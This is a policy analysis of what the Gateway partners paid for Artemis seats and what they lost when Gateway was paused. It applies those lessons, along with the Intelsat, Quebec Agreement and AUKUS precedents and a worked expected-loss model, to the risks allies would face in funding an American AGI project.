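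The figure is hard to reproduce as a measure of spending. Canada had spent at most about $490 million by April 2026, on the estimates above, and Europe's "hundreds of millions of euros" can hardly be much more than $1 billion. Japan would then need to have spent at least $1.5 billion, which is a lot for equipment that goes inside other partners' modules. Total spending of $1–2 billion seems more likely, though Japan's part of that is a guess.

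The estimate is more plausible as the cost of everything the partners had agreed to build. Canada's contracts alone come to about $950 million, and I-Hab was years from completion. But partners can still stop before spending the rest of the money, so not all of it is stranded. Even an accurate total of what they have spent would overstate their loss, because it would not subtract the value of Hansen's flight or of reusable work.

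### What each seat seems to have cost

Dividing a partner's spending by its promised flights gives a rough price per seat:

- Canada's contracts come to about C$663 million a flight, or $475 million.
- Italy's habitat comes to $2.5 billion a landing, if the figure NASA's administrator gave is right.
- Europe's two service modules come to €144 million for each of its three flights. Adding the €600 million assumed above for the Gateway modules raises this to €344 million, and Europe would have had to spend more to finish them.

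No such figure is available for Japan's landings or the Emirati flight, because neither the rover arrangement nor the airlock announcement included a price for the hardware.

These sums are poor guides to what NASA charges for a seat because they measure what a partner spends, which can differ widely from what the equipment is worth to NASA. Europe spent about €1.1 billion developing the service module and building the first two. If a third of that is counted toward the two modules that earn seats, Europe's cost rises from €144 million to about €267 million a flight, although NASA receives the same hardware.

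The flights also differ, and some deals include other benefits, such as research time on Gateway for Canada or delivery of Japan's rover to the Moon.

A price per promised seat also ignores the risk of losing the seat. If a flight has an even chance of happening, its real cost is twice the stated price. By April 2026, Canada had paid between C$527 million and C$677 million for one completed flight, while Europe had spent several hundred million euros and had yet to receive one.

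### The Emirati airlock as a further test

The United Arab Emirates was the last partner to join Gateway, so it had less time to spend money on the station. It promised the airlock in January 2024, and SpaceNews reported that the crown prince of Dubai expected the project to finish in 2030. In February 2025, Thales Alenia Space announced its contract to build the airlock, which was to launch on Artemis VI in 2031, according to the Wikipedia article *Crew and Science Airlock Module*. The Mohammed bin Rashid Space Centre in Dubai would then run and maintain the airlock.

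The Emirates' answers to the four questions in the table look like those for Japan's Gateway equipment. NASA no longer needs an airlock in lunar orbit. A surface base will need airlocks, but they must cope with gravity and dust. No Emirati had flown on Artemis, and the seat NASA promised was on a flight to the station. If NASA gives seats to the partners whose contributions it needs, the Emirates should have lost its seat unless it could offer something else.

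The public record fits this so far, but only because nobody has announced a new flight. Three days after the pause, the Dubai centre reaffirmed its partnership with NASA in a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *UAE welcomes new direction as Nasa pauses Gateway lunar project* (2026). The quoted passages mention neither the airlock nor the seat. They stress the centre's "own lunar capabilities", which suggests it was already looking beyond Gateway.

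The Emirates still works with NASA. Combs (2026), in *UAE astronauts prepare for Moon by training in New Mexico*, reported that Emirati astronauts were taking part in NASA's geology training in June. Geology is more useful on the surface than on a station, so NASA may still regard them as candidates for a landing. But training costs much less than a seat and does not commit NASA to a mission.

If NASA lands an Emirati on the Moon without asking for new hardware, that would suggest diplomacy matters more, and equipment less, than this explanation holds. Washington has a reason to be generous, because the Emirates has also signed a memorandum on China's planned lunar research station, according to the Atlantic Council's *Repurposing NASA’s Gateway partnerships in the face of ‘Ignition’* (2026).

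### Did favour, politics or luck matter more?

NASA may have rewarded the partners that were easiest to work with, and Japan is the best example. The Atlantic Council reports that in May 2025, when the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget, Japan's space agency offered to support cheaper lunar missions and match its contributions to NASA's preferred goals. Japan still had both landings ten months later.

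Good relations may have helped Japan, but the other partners don't fit this pattern. The Emirates welcomed NASA's new direction but has no announced flight. ESA's director general publicly pressed NASA over Europe's role, yet ESA had an astronaut on a crew by June. Canada's government had been in a bitter trade dispute with Washington since early 2025, but Hansen still flew.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told countries that wanted a role in Artemis that the president had instructed NASA to make only good deals, according to Emarat Al Youm (2026), an Emirati newspaper summarising an Ars Technica report. He added that trying to satisfy every country had sometimes slowed the mission. The newspaper gave Italy's habitat and Japan's rover as examples of what NASA now wants. The article supports the view that useful hardware earns seats, but Isaacman had a reason to present NASA as a tough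 negotiator.

Politics within the United States probably mattered more than diplomacy. Congress kept Orion flying beyond Artemis III and had its own reasons to, since Artemis's main contractors have more than 2,700 suppliers across 47 states, according to a NASA count cited by Novaspace. NASA therefore needs the service module partly because of American politics. But congressional funding did not save Gateway.

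Politics within Europe could affect which country flew first, but not whether NASA offered a place. The two agencies' leaders differ on what decides that offer. ESA's Josef Aschbacher called the Artemis III assignment the first step in a negotiation. According to The Space Review's *Artemis 3 take shape* (2026), NASA's Isaacman wrote that "the crew selection does not involve any political appointees" and that the Astronaut Office picks the people most likely to make the mission succeed. He was answering complaints that the crew included no women, so he may not have been thinking about nationality.

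Both accounts could be true if the agencies agreed to include a European and the Astronaut Office then approved Luca Parmitano. But if Isaacman's account is complete, the seat is weak evidence that the service module gave Europe any bargaining power.

Luck played a part. Canada negotiated an early flight but did not choose when the pause came. If Artemis II had slipped by another year, NASA would have had time to reconsider the crew.

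Japan and Europe were also lucky that NASA kept crewed landings and Orion. But when they signed, they could have judged each piece of hardware by how many possible NASA plans would need it. The service module was the safest choice, because every Orion mission needs one. NASA needs the rover only if astronauts spend time on the surface, and it needed I-Hab only if it built Gateway.

### Why five contributions prove little

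Five contributions are a very small sample, and they are not independent, because three partners made them to one programme and one agency's decision affected them all on the same day. Another administrator might have kept Gateway and delayed the base, which would have reversed several of the answers in the table.

Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations, and the partners' cases cover only a few. The most useful missing case is a partner whose hardware NASA had dropped but whose promised seat was on a landing several years away. If NASA still provided the seat, the wording of the deal would matter more than the record so far suggests. Hansen's flight comes closest, but it was too near launch to test this.

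Judging what NASA needs is also easier after it has announced its plans. The results are not final, because only one of the nine seats NASA promised Gateway's partners has carried an astronaut.

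## How an allied share in an American AGI project would be exposed

In late 2026 there is no American AGI project for an ally to join. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and Washington relies mostly on their voluntary cooperation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new official term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers only vaguely to future laws. President Trump called it "morally binding". Even NASA's promise to Canada of reasonable efforts was firmer, because it was in a treaty.

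Washington can also compel companies. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but ten days later the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce ended its order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported that access began returning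 the next day.

### Japan's stake in the Genesis Mission

One government-led AI programme, the Genesis Mission, does have a foreign contributor. The Department of Energy has led the programme since November 2025, and its aim is to speed up science with AI. It is a collection of research projects, 297 in the first year according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and is not an attempt to build AGI. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

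Japan became the first foreign partner on 4 June. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, "subject to the availability of future appropriations". Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and automated laboratories. MEXT, which negotiated Japan's Artemis seats, is one of the two Japanese ministries behind the deal.

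The $1 billion partnership between the US and Japan on the Genesis Mission somewhat resembles barter. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said the sum reflects the computers, data, facilities and expertise that each side brings, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). The two governments gave each other's researchers the same permissions as their own, but when they signed, they had not settled how to share important data.

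Japan has much less at risk here than it had on Gateway. It is probably spending most of its half on its own institutes and computers, which would still be useful if Congress stopped paying for the American half. Research results should also arrive throughout the five years. A share in an AGI project would be riskier because the partners would be paying for a single product, and much of its value might come only at the end.

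### What allies would pay and what they would get

One of the more detailed proposals is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford. Its model is Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Members put in capital and paid to use the network. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. Their companies won contracts only if they were competitive on price and quality.

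The United States began with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after the founding agreement, so members did not have to wait long for a benefit.

MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could contribute money or in-kind support. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions, and the right to buy the most advanced chips. They would promise not to train models above a set size without the project's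 approval.

Allies would contribute far larger sums than in the Gateway deals. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion, or about $19 billion each on average. That total is roughly a hundred times what all the Gateway partners together had probably spent on hardware.

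MacAskill's voting rules would protect allies against some American decisions, but not against a decision to end the project. Major decisions, which include choosing the company that builds the models, deploying the models and amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. The rules don't count budget decisions or ending the project as major, so these would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.

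The draft also has no clause on withdrawal, or on who would get the assets if the project closed. MacAskill calls the paper a work in progress and expects to be wrong on the specifics, so this may be an oversight. But even Canada's Gateway agreement, which covered termination, gave Canada no right to compensation.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a more military project in the essay *Situational Awareness*. *AGI as National Security*, a summary of the argument, describes American labs merging "voluntarily" into a government effort by 2027 or 2028 and Congress paying trillions of dollars for it. Democracies would form a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement, which governed Britain's part in the American atomic bomb project. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found no merger, no trillions in funding and no coordinated coalition by May 2026, although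 some of the deadlines had not yet passed.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a multinational alternative to an American project, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly and share the benefits equitably. The paper does not address whether a worldwide ban on other projects is politically feasible. An ally would depend less on one decision in Washington, but it would have no project of its own to fall back on if the consortium collapsed.

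After the June order, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that doing without the United States would cost a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia about $500 billion over four years, with most of the early money coming from their treasuries. Leicht doubts that governments would pay this and still prefers deals for access to American models. Europe has yet to approve €10 billion for its own crew vehicle, so it seems very unlikely to fund its share of $500 billion if an AGI partnership failed.

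Neither of Forethought's papers mentions Gateway. The comparison below is an inference from the space record, and none of these authors has endorsed it.

### The project ends, moves on or keeps the results

"Cancellation" can mean three things for an ally. The project might end, it might continue in a form that does not need the ally, or it might succeed and the United States might keep the ally's share of the results.

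The X-38, the crew return vehicle that NASA terminated in 2002, was an example of a project ending.

Gateway is mainly evidence about how partners fare when a project changes its plan and continues. For the engineers working on I-Hab, the pause was close to a cancellation, but NASA was still going to the Moon and kept the partner hardware that suited its new plan.

An AGI project could change in a similar way if Washington merged several labs and moved their work to secure sites in the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives a possible reason for doing so, warning that a national project using existing supply chains could bring Chinese sabotage into its data centres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. Its main concern is China, but officials who accepted the argument might also decide that data centres in Canada or Norway were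 harder to guard than those in Texas.

Gateway provides almost no evidence about a project that succeeds and then shuts its partners out. NASA has not yet landed anyone on the Moon under Artemis, and it honoured its promise of a first seat for Canada.

The atomic bomb is a better precedent. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, and British scientists joined the work at Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war unless both sides chose to end it. In 1946, a year after the first successful test, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets with any other country. The wartime agreements were secret, so Congress legislated largely without knowing about them. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and the two countries did not resume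 full cooperation until 1958.

With Intelsat, by contrast, the United States kept its promise to renegotiate the founding terms. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company.

The difference may be that the United States still needed other countries once the satellite technology worked, but not once the bomb did. A global satellite network required ground stations abroad, and Washington wanted to use it to win over governments that might otherwise have leaned towards Moscow.

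AGI has some features of both. American AI companies want foreign customers, which gives Washington a reason to keep allies supplied. But Forethought accepts that AGI will have more important military uses than communications satellites did. The United States made concessions on Intelsat partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, and it may be less willing to make them if its lead in AI is growing. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce a promise against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

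The exposure formula understates this kind of loss because it leaves out gains an ally was promised but never received. Suppose an ally puts $19 billion into a $1 trillion AGI project, the project earns $10 trillion, and Washington keeps the ally's share. The formula would put the ally's exposure at $19 billion at most, although the ally was denied about $190 billion.

### What an ally could take back

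| Contribution | If the project ends | If it continues without the ally | If it succeeds and the ally gets no share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | A claim on leftover assets, if the agreement gives one | The same claim, with a dispute over its value | Little without American consent |
| Data centres and power | Rent or sale, if demand holds up | Rent or sale, perhaps to another American company | Buildings, power and ageing chips |
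| Chip-making equipment | Sales to other customers | Sales until the United States has its own supply | Future sales, with less bargaining power |
| Researchers | Their knowledge, if they may use it | The same, with stricter secrecy likely | Skills that AGI may have made less valuable |
| Data | The ally's own copy | The ally's own copy, with another in American hands | The ally's own copy, after the model has learned from it |
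| A promise not to build a rival | Freedom to start, years late | Freedom to start, if the treaty allows | Probably too late |

Cash is the hardest contribution to recover, because money spent on electricity and salaries leaves nothing to sell. Equity would at least give the ally a claim on what remained. In MacAskill's draft, the organisation owns the models, so a member would own part of them indirectly. But a 2 percent stake is weak protection if the majority owner decides not to pay out. If the US government merged the project into a national programme, the partners would also have to agree on a price for an unfinished AI system. Barter deals raise a similar pricing problem, though partners who contributed cash would at least know what each had paid.

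Data centres are a much safer contribution than a space station module, because many companies can use them. Leicht reports that Anthropic was paying its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent its Colossus computing cluster. xAI could have used that capacity to compete at the frontier, so renting it out is close to a real example of salvage, whereas no Gateway supplier had a comparable customer waiting.

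However, the chips inside lose value quickly. Suppose an ally spends $10 billion on a data centre, with $6 billion going on chips that lose a third of their value each year and $4 billion on buildings and a power supply that keep their value. After two years the chips would be worth about $2.7 billion and the whole site about $6.7 billion. After five years the chips would be worth about $0.8 billion. These rates are assumptions, but on any plausible figures the buildings and power supply would hold their value longer than the chips.

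Resale would also depend on why the project stopped. If Washington chose a different design, other companies would probably want the capacity. If AI disappointed investors, or governments halted large training runs as too dangerous, every owner of such a site would be looking for tenants at the same time. An ally that wanted to keep its site up to date would need new American chips, and Leicht thinks Washington could easily block their export.

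If the Netherlands contributed chip-making equipment and the project ended, very little of that equipment would be left without a use. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, sells them to chipmakers with many other customers. The Dutch government could offer the project priority, either by making sure the project's suppliers received machines first or by blocking sales to its rivals. If the project ended, the cost would be the sales ASML had given up.

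These machines are the closest thing in AI to Orion's service module, because the United States cannot yet replace them. But each Orion mission needs a new module, because the old one burns up, while a chip keeps working for years after delivery. Forethought notes that the United States might stop depending on ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC if it developed its own industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. The Dutch would therefore have the most influence before the project bought its chips.

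Researchers can go home and take what they know with them. Leicht describes hiring people from American labs as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage, because they bring the labs' techniques. That makes people a better investment than most hardware, but Leicht expects labs to share less internally, so each researcher would have less to take home. A secret government project could go further and forbid researchers to use what they had learned. Canada faces a milder version of this problem with its robotic arm, because its Gateway agreement restricts what it may do with American technical data.

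Foreign researchers could also be unable to work. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those in the United States. A second letter two weeks later exempted them for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

An ally that contributes data still has it afterwards. If the project collapsed, a country that had shared medical records could still use them for its own research. But it could not take them back, because once developers have trained a model on the records, deleting the files will not remove everything the model has learned. The ally would then have nothing left to withhold, so it would be unwise to hand over its data before settling the terms. Japan and the United States had not yet settled theirs when they signed the Genesis deal.

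Canada could stop work on Gateway and reuse some of its designs, but an ally that had promised not to build a rival and stayed out of frontier AI for four years would have no comparable work to reuse. It would have to hire a team and buy computing capacity when the American companies were already far ahead. This could easily cost more than any item in the ally's budget for the project, and it would not appear in the accounts.

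### The risks that carry over

A project that relied on public money would face the same yearly funding votes as Gateway. Genesis depends on five years of appropriations, most of which Congress has yet to make. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different president will write the later budget requests. Even favourable votes might not protect the project, since NASA stopped Gateway when Congress had already funded it through 2028.

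If companies paid for the project instead, the ally would depend on investors rather than congressional appropriations. Investors can also change their minds, and they have no obligation to consult a foreign government.

Allies had no more warning in June than Airbus had in March. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a way around the model's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified a recall.

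Leicht argues that the administration responded to a domestic cybersecurity problem with the strongest tool available and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. This is an outsider's reading of the administration's motives, but it fits what happened with Gateway, which NASA did not drop to harm Europe. Even a partner on excellent terms with Washington can lose from a decision that has nothing to do with that partner.

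It is less certain that the benefits would come last. Gateway's partners could not use the station until it was built. An AI project produces useful models long before it reaches AGI, and allies could get access to each one as it appeared. They would then recover some of their money along the way, as Intelsat's members did. If they agreed to wait for AGI, they would be in the same position as a partner that delivers its hardware years before its astronaut flies.

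### Where Gateway is a poor guide

Access to a model is a less secure return on an ally's contribution than a seat on a mission. Jeremy Hansen has flown around the Moon, and no later decision can undo that. An ally that has used a model for two years has benefited for that long, but it could lose access the next day.

The June order lasted 18 days, which is short for a space programme but long for a hospital or tax office that relies on the model. Access also returned unevenly. MLex (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations and would work with the government to expand access to a wider group of partners, including foreign ones.

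A contract with a company would protect an ally better than NASA's commitments protected its partners if the company broke the deal for its own reasons, but not if the government blocked delivery. NASA owed its partners reasonable efforts, subject to funding, whereas a company can promise a particular service and agree to damages for failing to provide it. But contracts often excuse a supplier when the law forbids delivery, so an ally that lost access through an export order might not even receive damages.

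The June order also shows how hard it is to predict where the government's powers end. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to cloud software was not one. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the order soon afterwards, so the court may never decide the question.

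The biggest difference from Gateway is how much the United States would want the project. NASA could drop Gateway because Orion could meet the lander without it. If American leaders believed AGI would settle their competition with China, they probably wouldn't stop the project over a few years' delay or a large cost overrun. An ally's contribution would then be much less likely to end up like I-Hab.

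But the same belief would make them more reluctant to share the result. A government that thought a system would be decisive would worry about leaks from every partner with access to it, and after the project succeeded, it would need those partners' money and chips much less. As the project came to seem more important in Washington, an ally would therefore face less risk of cancellation but more risk of being shut out.

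Allies have an advantage that Gateway's partners lacked, because the United States depends on several of them for AI equipment, chips and talent. In Gateway, Europe had the service module, but Canada and Japan had nothing that NASA needed for its first landing. Forethought suggests that the countries the United States depends on for AI could form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. ESA's members pool their money in a similar way, but Italy made its own deal with NASA a week after the pause. Leicht expects the United States to try to split any allied AI coalition by offering individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls.

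## Terms that would limit an ally's loss

An ally cannot stop the United States from changing its plans for an AGI project, but it can limit its own loss. Its best protection is to receive something valuable each year in return for that year's payment, so that the project never owes it much. A promise of compensation is harder to get under American law.

### Benefits every year

In the simplest arrangement, the ally pays once a year for a defined benefit over the next twelve months. The benefit could be computing time, places for its researchers, or access to each new model as soon as American agencies get it. The ally makes the next payment only after the project has delivered. Canada benefited from a similar arrangement on Artemis, because Jeremy Hansen flew before Canada had built its robotic arm.

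The two sides would have to price each benefit, which barter deals don't require. The ally would probably also have to accept a smaller share of the final system, since it would have received part of the value early.

Washington might refuse because every early user is another possible source of leaks. It would also have less leverage over an ally that could take two years of benefits and then leave. The ally could ease that worry by agreeing to give a year's notice before it stopped paying.

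### Assets on the ally's soil

An ally could contribute a data centre by building it on its own territory, keeping the title and leasing the capacity to the project. If the project ended, the ally could look for another tenant. In a similar way, Canada still owns its robotic arm and is redesigning it for the lunar surface.

If the site depends on American chips and software, the ally would need export licences as well as ownership. These licences, granted at the start, would let it keep using the equipment and lease it to others after the project ends. Without them, the ally could own the chips but have no permission to run them for anyone else.

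The ally might pay more for power at home than the project would pay in Texas, and it would bear the cost as the chips aged. Washington would object mainly on security grounds, because valuable models would be kept in a building another government controlled. Washington might agree to use the site for less sensitive work, such as running older models, but that work is easier to move elsewhere, so the ally would have less influence.

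### Something the project keeps needing

Europe kept some bargaining power after the Gateway pause because every Orion flight uses up a service module. An AI project likewise needs a continuous supply of electricity, and chip-making machines need spare parts and regular maintenance. An ally could supply these under one- or two-year contracts instead of delivering everything at the start. It would then have less money at risk at any moment, and the project would have a reason to keep it as a partner.

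The ally would have to remain a better supplier than its competitors, which could mean years of investment. Its companies might also have to turn away other customers. American officials would dislike depending on a foreign supplier and might pay for a domestic replacement. Developing one would take time, though, and the project's leaders might accept the dependence for several years if they were in a hurry.

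### A promise tied to the aim

Japan's two lunar landings survived the pause partly because they did not depend on Gateway. An ally joining an AGI project could likewise avoid tying its benefits to one laboratory, model or data centre. It could ask for access to the most capable AI system the US government funds or operates, whoever builds it, on the same terms as American civilian agencies.

A broadly worded promise would be easier to dispute. If Washington offered a weaker version of the system, the ally would struggle to prove a breach. The ally would do better to ask for a specific benefit, with the broad promise as a fallback if that benefit disappeared.

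Washington might object to committing later presidents to share systems that nobody has designed yet, some of them military. It would almost certainly want a national security exception. The ally should try to limit that exception to named uses, because officials could describe almost any powerful AI system as a security matter.

### Compensation and the Antideficiency Act

The most direct protection is a payment from the United States if it ends the project. The Antideficiency Act is an obstacle because it bars federal officials from committing the government to pay money before Congress has appropriated it, unless another law allows them to. An official who knowingly breaks it can face a fine or prison. An agency therefore could not simply promise to refund an ally's contributions in five years, especially if the size of the refund were unknown.

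The US government regularly pays companies whose work it cancels. Most federal contracts let an agency terminate "for convenience", meaning even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier can then claim its costs so far, a reasonable profit on the work it has done and the expense of shutting the work down. It cannot claim the profit it expected on the unfinished work, and its claim for the work cannot normally exceed the contract price.

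These payments are legal because the agency sets money aside when it signs the contract. In a barter, it sets nothing aside because it isn't spending money. This put Gateway's American contractors in a better position than its foreign partners. Northrop Grumman could bill NASA for its costs on HALO, but ESA had no such contract for I-Hab.

An ally could get round the problem in several ways:

- Congress could appropriate a reserve at the start and allow the project to use it only for termination payments.
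- The project could buy computing from a company that the ally owns, under an ordinary federal contract with a termination clause.
- Congress could authorise a contract covering several years, with a maximum cancellation charge. Agencies already use such contracts for some large purchases.
- The ally could put its own money in escrow, meaning an account held by a third party, which would release it as the project reached agreed milestones.

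A federal purchase contract could also protect an ally's money better than a treaty. A company can sue over the contract in the US Court of Federal Claims, and the Treasury has a permanent appropriation for paying judgments. That court generally cannot hear a claim that depends on a treaty.

Escrow is the easiest of these to arrange because it needs no American money. But it protects only money that has not yet been released, which the ally would have to leave idle. The project might also refuse escrow because it needs cash early to order chips and power equipment. The options that use American money would require Congress to set aside funds it could otherwise spend, and members might ask why they should insure a foreign government.

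### A funded alternative

An ally with its own computing capacity and a team able to train models would lose less if the project ended. It could also refuse a poor offer while the project lasted. An alternative needs funding to be credible, and ESA's proposed crew vehicle still lacks that funding.

A complete alternative to American AI would be far too expensive for most countries, but an ally paying $2 billion a year toward the American project could set aside a further $400 million for a national team and a contract with a second supplier. This would preserve skills that take years to rebuild.

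Washington might see even this as a threat if it wanted members to promise not to train very large models on their own, as in MacAskill's draft treaty. An ally could accept such a limit on condition that it lapsed automatically if the project ended or cut off the ally's access. Washington would lose nothing by agreeing to this condition as long as it kept its side of the bargain.

### Australia's payments under AUKUS

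Australia has paid a large sum into an American programme with few of these protections. Under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy three Virginia-class nuclear-powered submarines. American shipyards have been building them too slowly to meet the US Navy's needs, so Australia is helping to pay for more capacity, on top of the price of the submarines.

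Australia has committed US$3 billion and had paid US$2 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to briefing papers in the Australian Submarine Agency's *ASA FOI 022 2526 Document for Release* (2026). It paid $500 million in each of the first two quarters of 2025 and $1 billion in the fourth. Earlier papers, in the agency's *ASA FOI 017 2526 Documents for Release* (2026), set out the rest as $100 million a year for ten years, adjusted for inflation. The later briefing leaves the exact timing to the two governments.

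Australia would probably get no refund if the submarines never came, although no official has said so plainly. At a Senate hearing in 2024, Greens senator David Shoebridge repeatedly asked Vice Admiral Jonathan Mead, head of the Australian Submarine Agency, whether the agreement had a clawback provision. Mead answered each time that the United States had committed to the transfer or that the question was hypothetical, according to the transcript in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. About a month later, assistant defence minister Matt Thistlethwaite answered a similar question by saying only that there had been "no indication at all" that the submarines would not arrive (Breaking Defense, *At NATO Summit, Aussie assistant defense minister dives into the future*, 2024).

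Journalists have been more definite. Curtis, in *Australia quietly sent non-refundable $1.5 billion to US for AUKUS ‘down payment’*, described the December 2025 payment of A$1.5 billion as non-refundable, but did not quote a clause to support this. Ministers would have strong reason to mention a refund clause if they had one, so their silence is fairly strong evidence that they do not.

The American law on the transfer, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the president to certify two things at least 270 days before handing over a submarine. Australia must have provided appropriate funds, and the transfer must be one that "will not degrade the United States undersea capabilities". Australia could therefore pay in full and still receive no submarine if the US Navy was short of them.

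The timing makes this worse. Curtis reports that transfers would begin in 2032. On the schedule of $100 million a year, Australia would have paid about $2.6 billion of its $3 billion by the end of 2031, before inflation. According to media reports summarised by the Australian Submarine Agency, the head of the US Navy told Congress in May 2026 that the yards would reach two submarines a year in the 2030s. So a president might have to decide on the first transfer before the yards reached that rate.

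The wider partnership is also easy to leave. Any of the three countries can end the agreement on nuclear materials and equipment with a year's written notice, according to AAP's *Latest AUKUS agreement offers escape route for US, UK*. An academic quoted in Breaking Defense's *AUKUS language contains exit clause for the US* (2024) called this standard treaty practice and pointed out that Australia could leave too. But by leaving, Australia would not recover money already spent on American shipyards.

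Australia's cash contribution has almost no salvage value. The United States plans to spend it on recruiting and training shipyard workers and on upgrading American facilities. Congress put the money in a special Treasury account, where it remains available until spent. The provisions on accepting and using the money contain no terms for returning it. Congress could have required the Treasury to refund any unspent balance if the transfer fell through, and Australia could have paid in stages as the yards built faster.

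Some of Australia's other spending is safer. In July 2026 it announced US$3.2 billion for a submarine yard in South Australia (South China Morning Post, *Australia ramps up Aukus funding with US$3.2 billion for nuclear submarine yard*, 2026). Australia would still have the yard if no Virginia-class submarine arrived. It intends to build a different submarine there with Britain, though it would need British reactors. Australia is also getting some benefits early, because its crews and technicians are training on allied submarines and a few of its companies have qualified as suppliers to American yards.

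Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said in October that the AUKUS submarines were still due in the early 2030s (The Jakarta Post, *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says*, 2026). But the plan has changed since Australia paid its US$2 billion. Australia will now receive three used submarines instead of one new and two used (The Nightly, *Defence boss defends AUKUS submarine changes*). Marles defended the change as simpler and much cheaper, so Australia may have wanted it too.

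### A worked example

Suppose an ally pays $2 billion a year for five years into an AGI project. Each year, after the ally has paid, there is a 15 percent chance that the United States cancels the project. If it does, the ally can salvage 30 percent of the money it has not yet received back in benefits. These figures are assumptions chosen to show how much the timing of benefits matters.

The project has an 85 percent chance of surviving year one and, if it does, a 15 percent chance of ending in year two, so the chance that it ends in year two is about 12.8 percent. By then the ally has paid $4 billion. If it has received nothing, it loses 70 percent of that, or $2.8 billion. If it has already received $2 billion in benefits for its first payment, only the second payment is at risk, and it loses $1.4 billion.

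| Year of cancellation | Chance | Paid so far | Loss if all benefits come after year five | Loss if each payment is repaid a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | $2 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2 | 12.8% | $4 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 3 | 10.8% | $6 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 4 | 9.2% | $8 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 5 | 7.8% | $10 billion | $7.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
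| Not cancelled | 44.4% | $10 billion | None | None |

The expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability, is about $2.1 billion if all the benefits come at the end and about $0.8 billion if they come yearly. The worst-case loss falls even more sharply, from $7 billion to $1.4 billion, and a finance minister may care more about that than about the average.

An ally that cared only about the average result could give up the $1.3 billion difference elsewhere in the deal to get yearly benefits. If each benefit took two years to arrive instead of one, the expected loss would be about $1.3 billion, so even slow benefits help.

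| Change to the assumptions | Expected loss, benefits after year five | Expected loss, benefits a year after each payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 5% yearly chance of cancellation | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 30% yearly chance of cancellation | $2.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Nothing to salvage | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 60% salvage | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
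| Two-thirds paid in year one, the rest spread evenly | $3.1 billion | $0.9 billion |

If the benefits come at the end, doubling the chance of cancellation raises the ally's expected loss by only about 30 percent, because the project tends to end sooner, when the ally has paid less. But paying two-thirds of the money in the first year, roughly as in Australia's schedule (last row), raises the loss by half.

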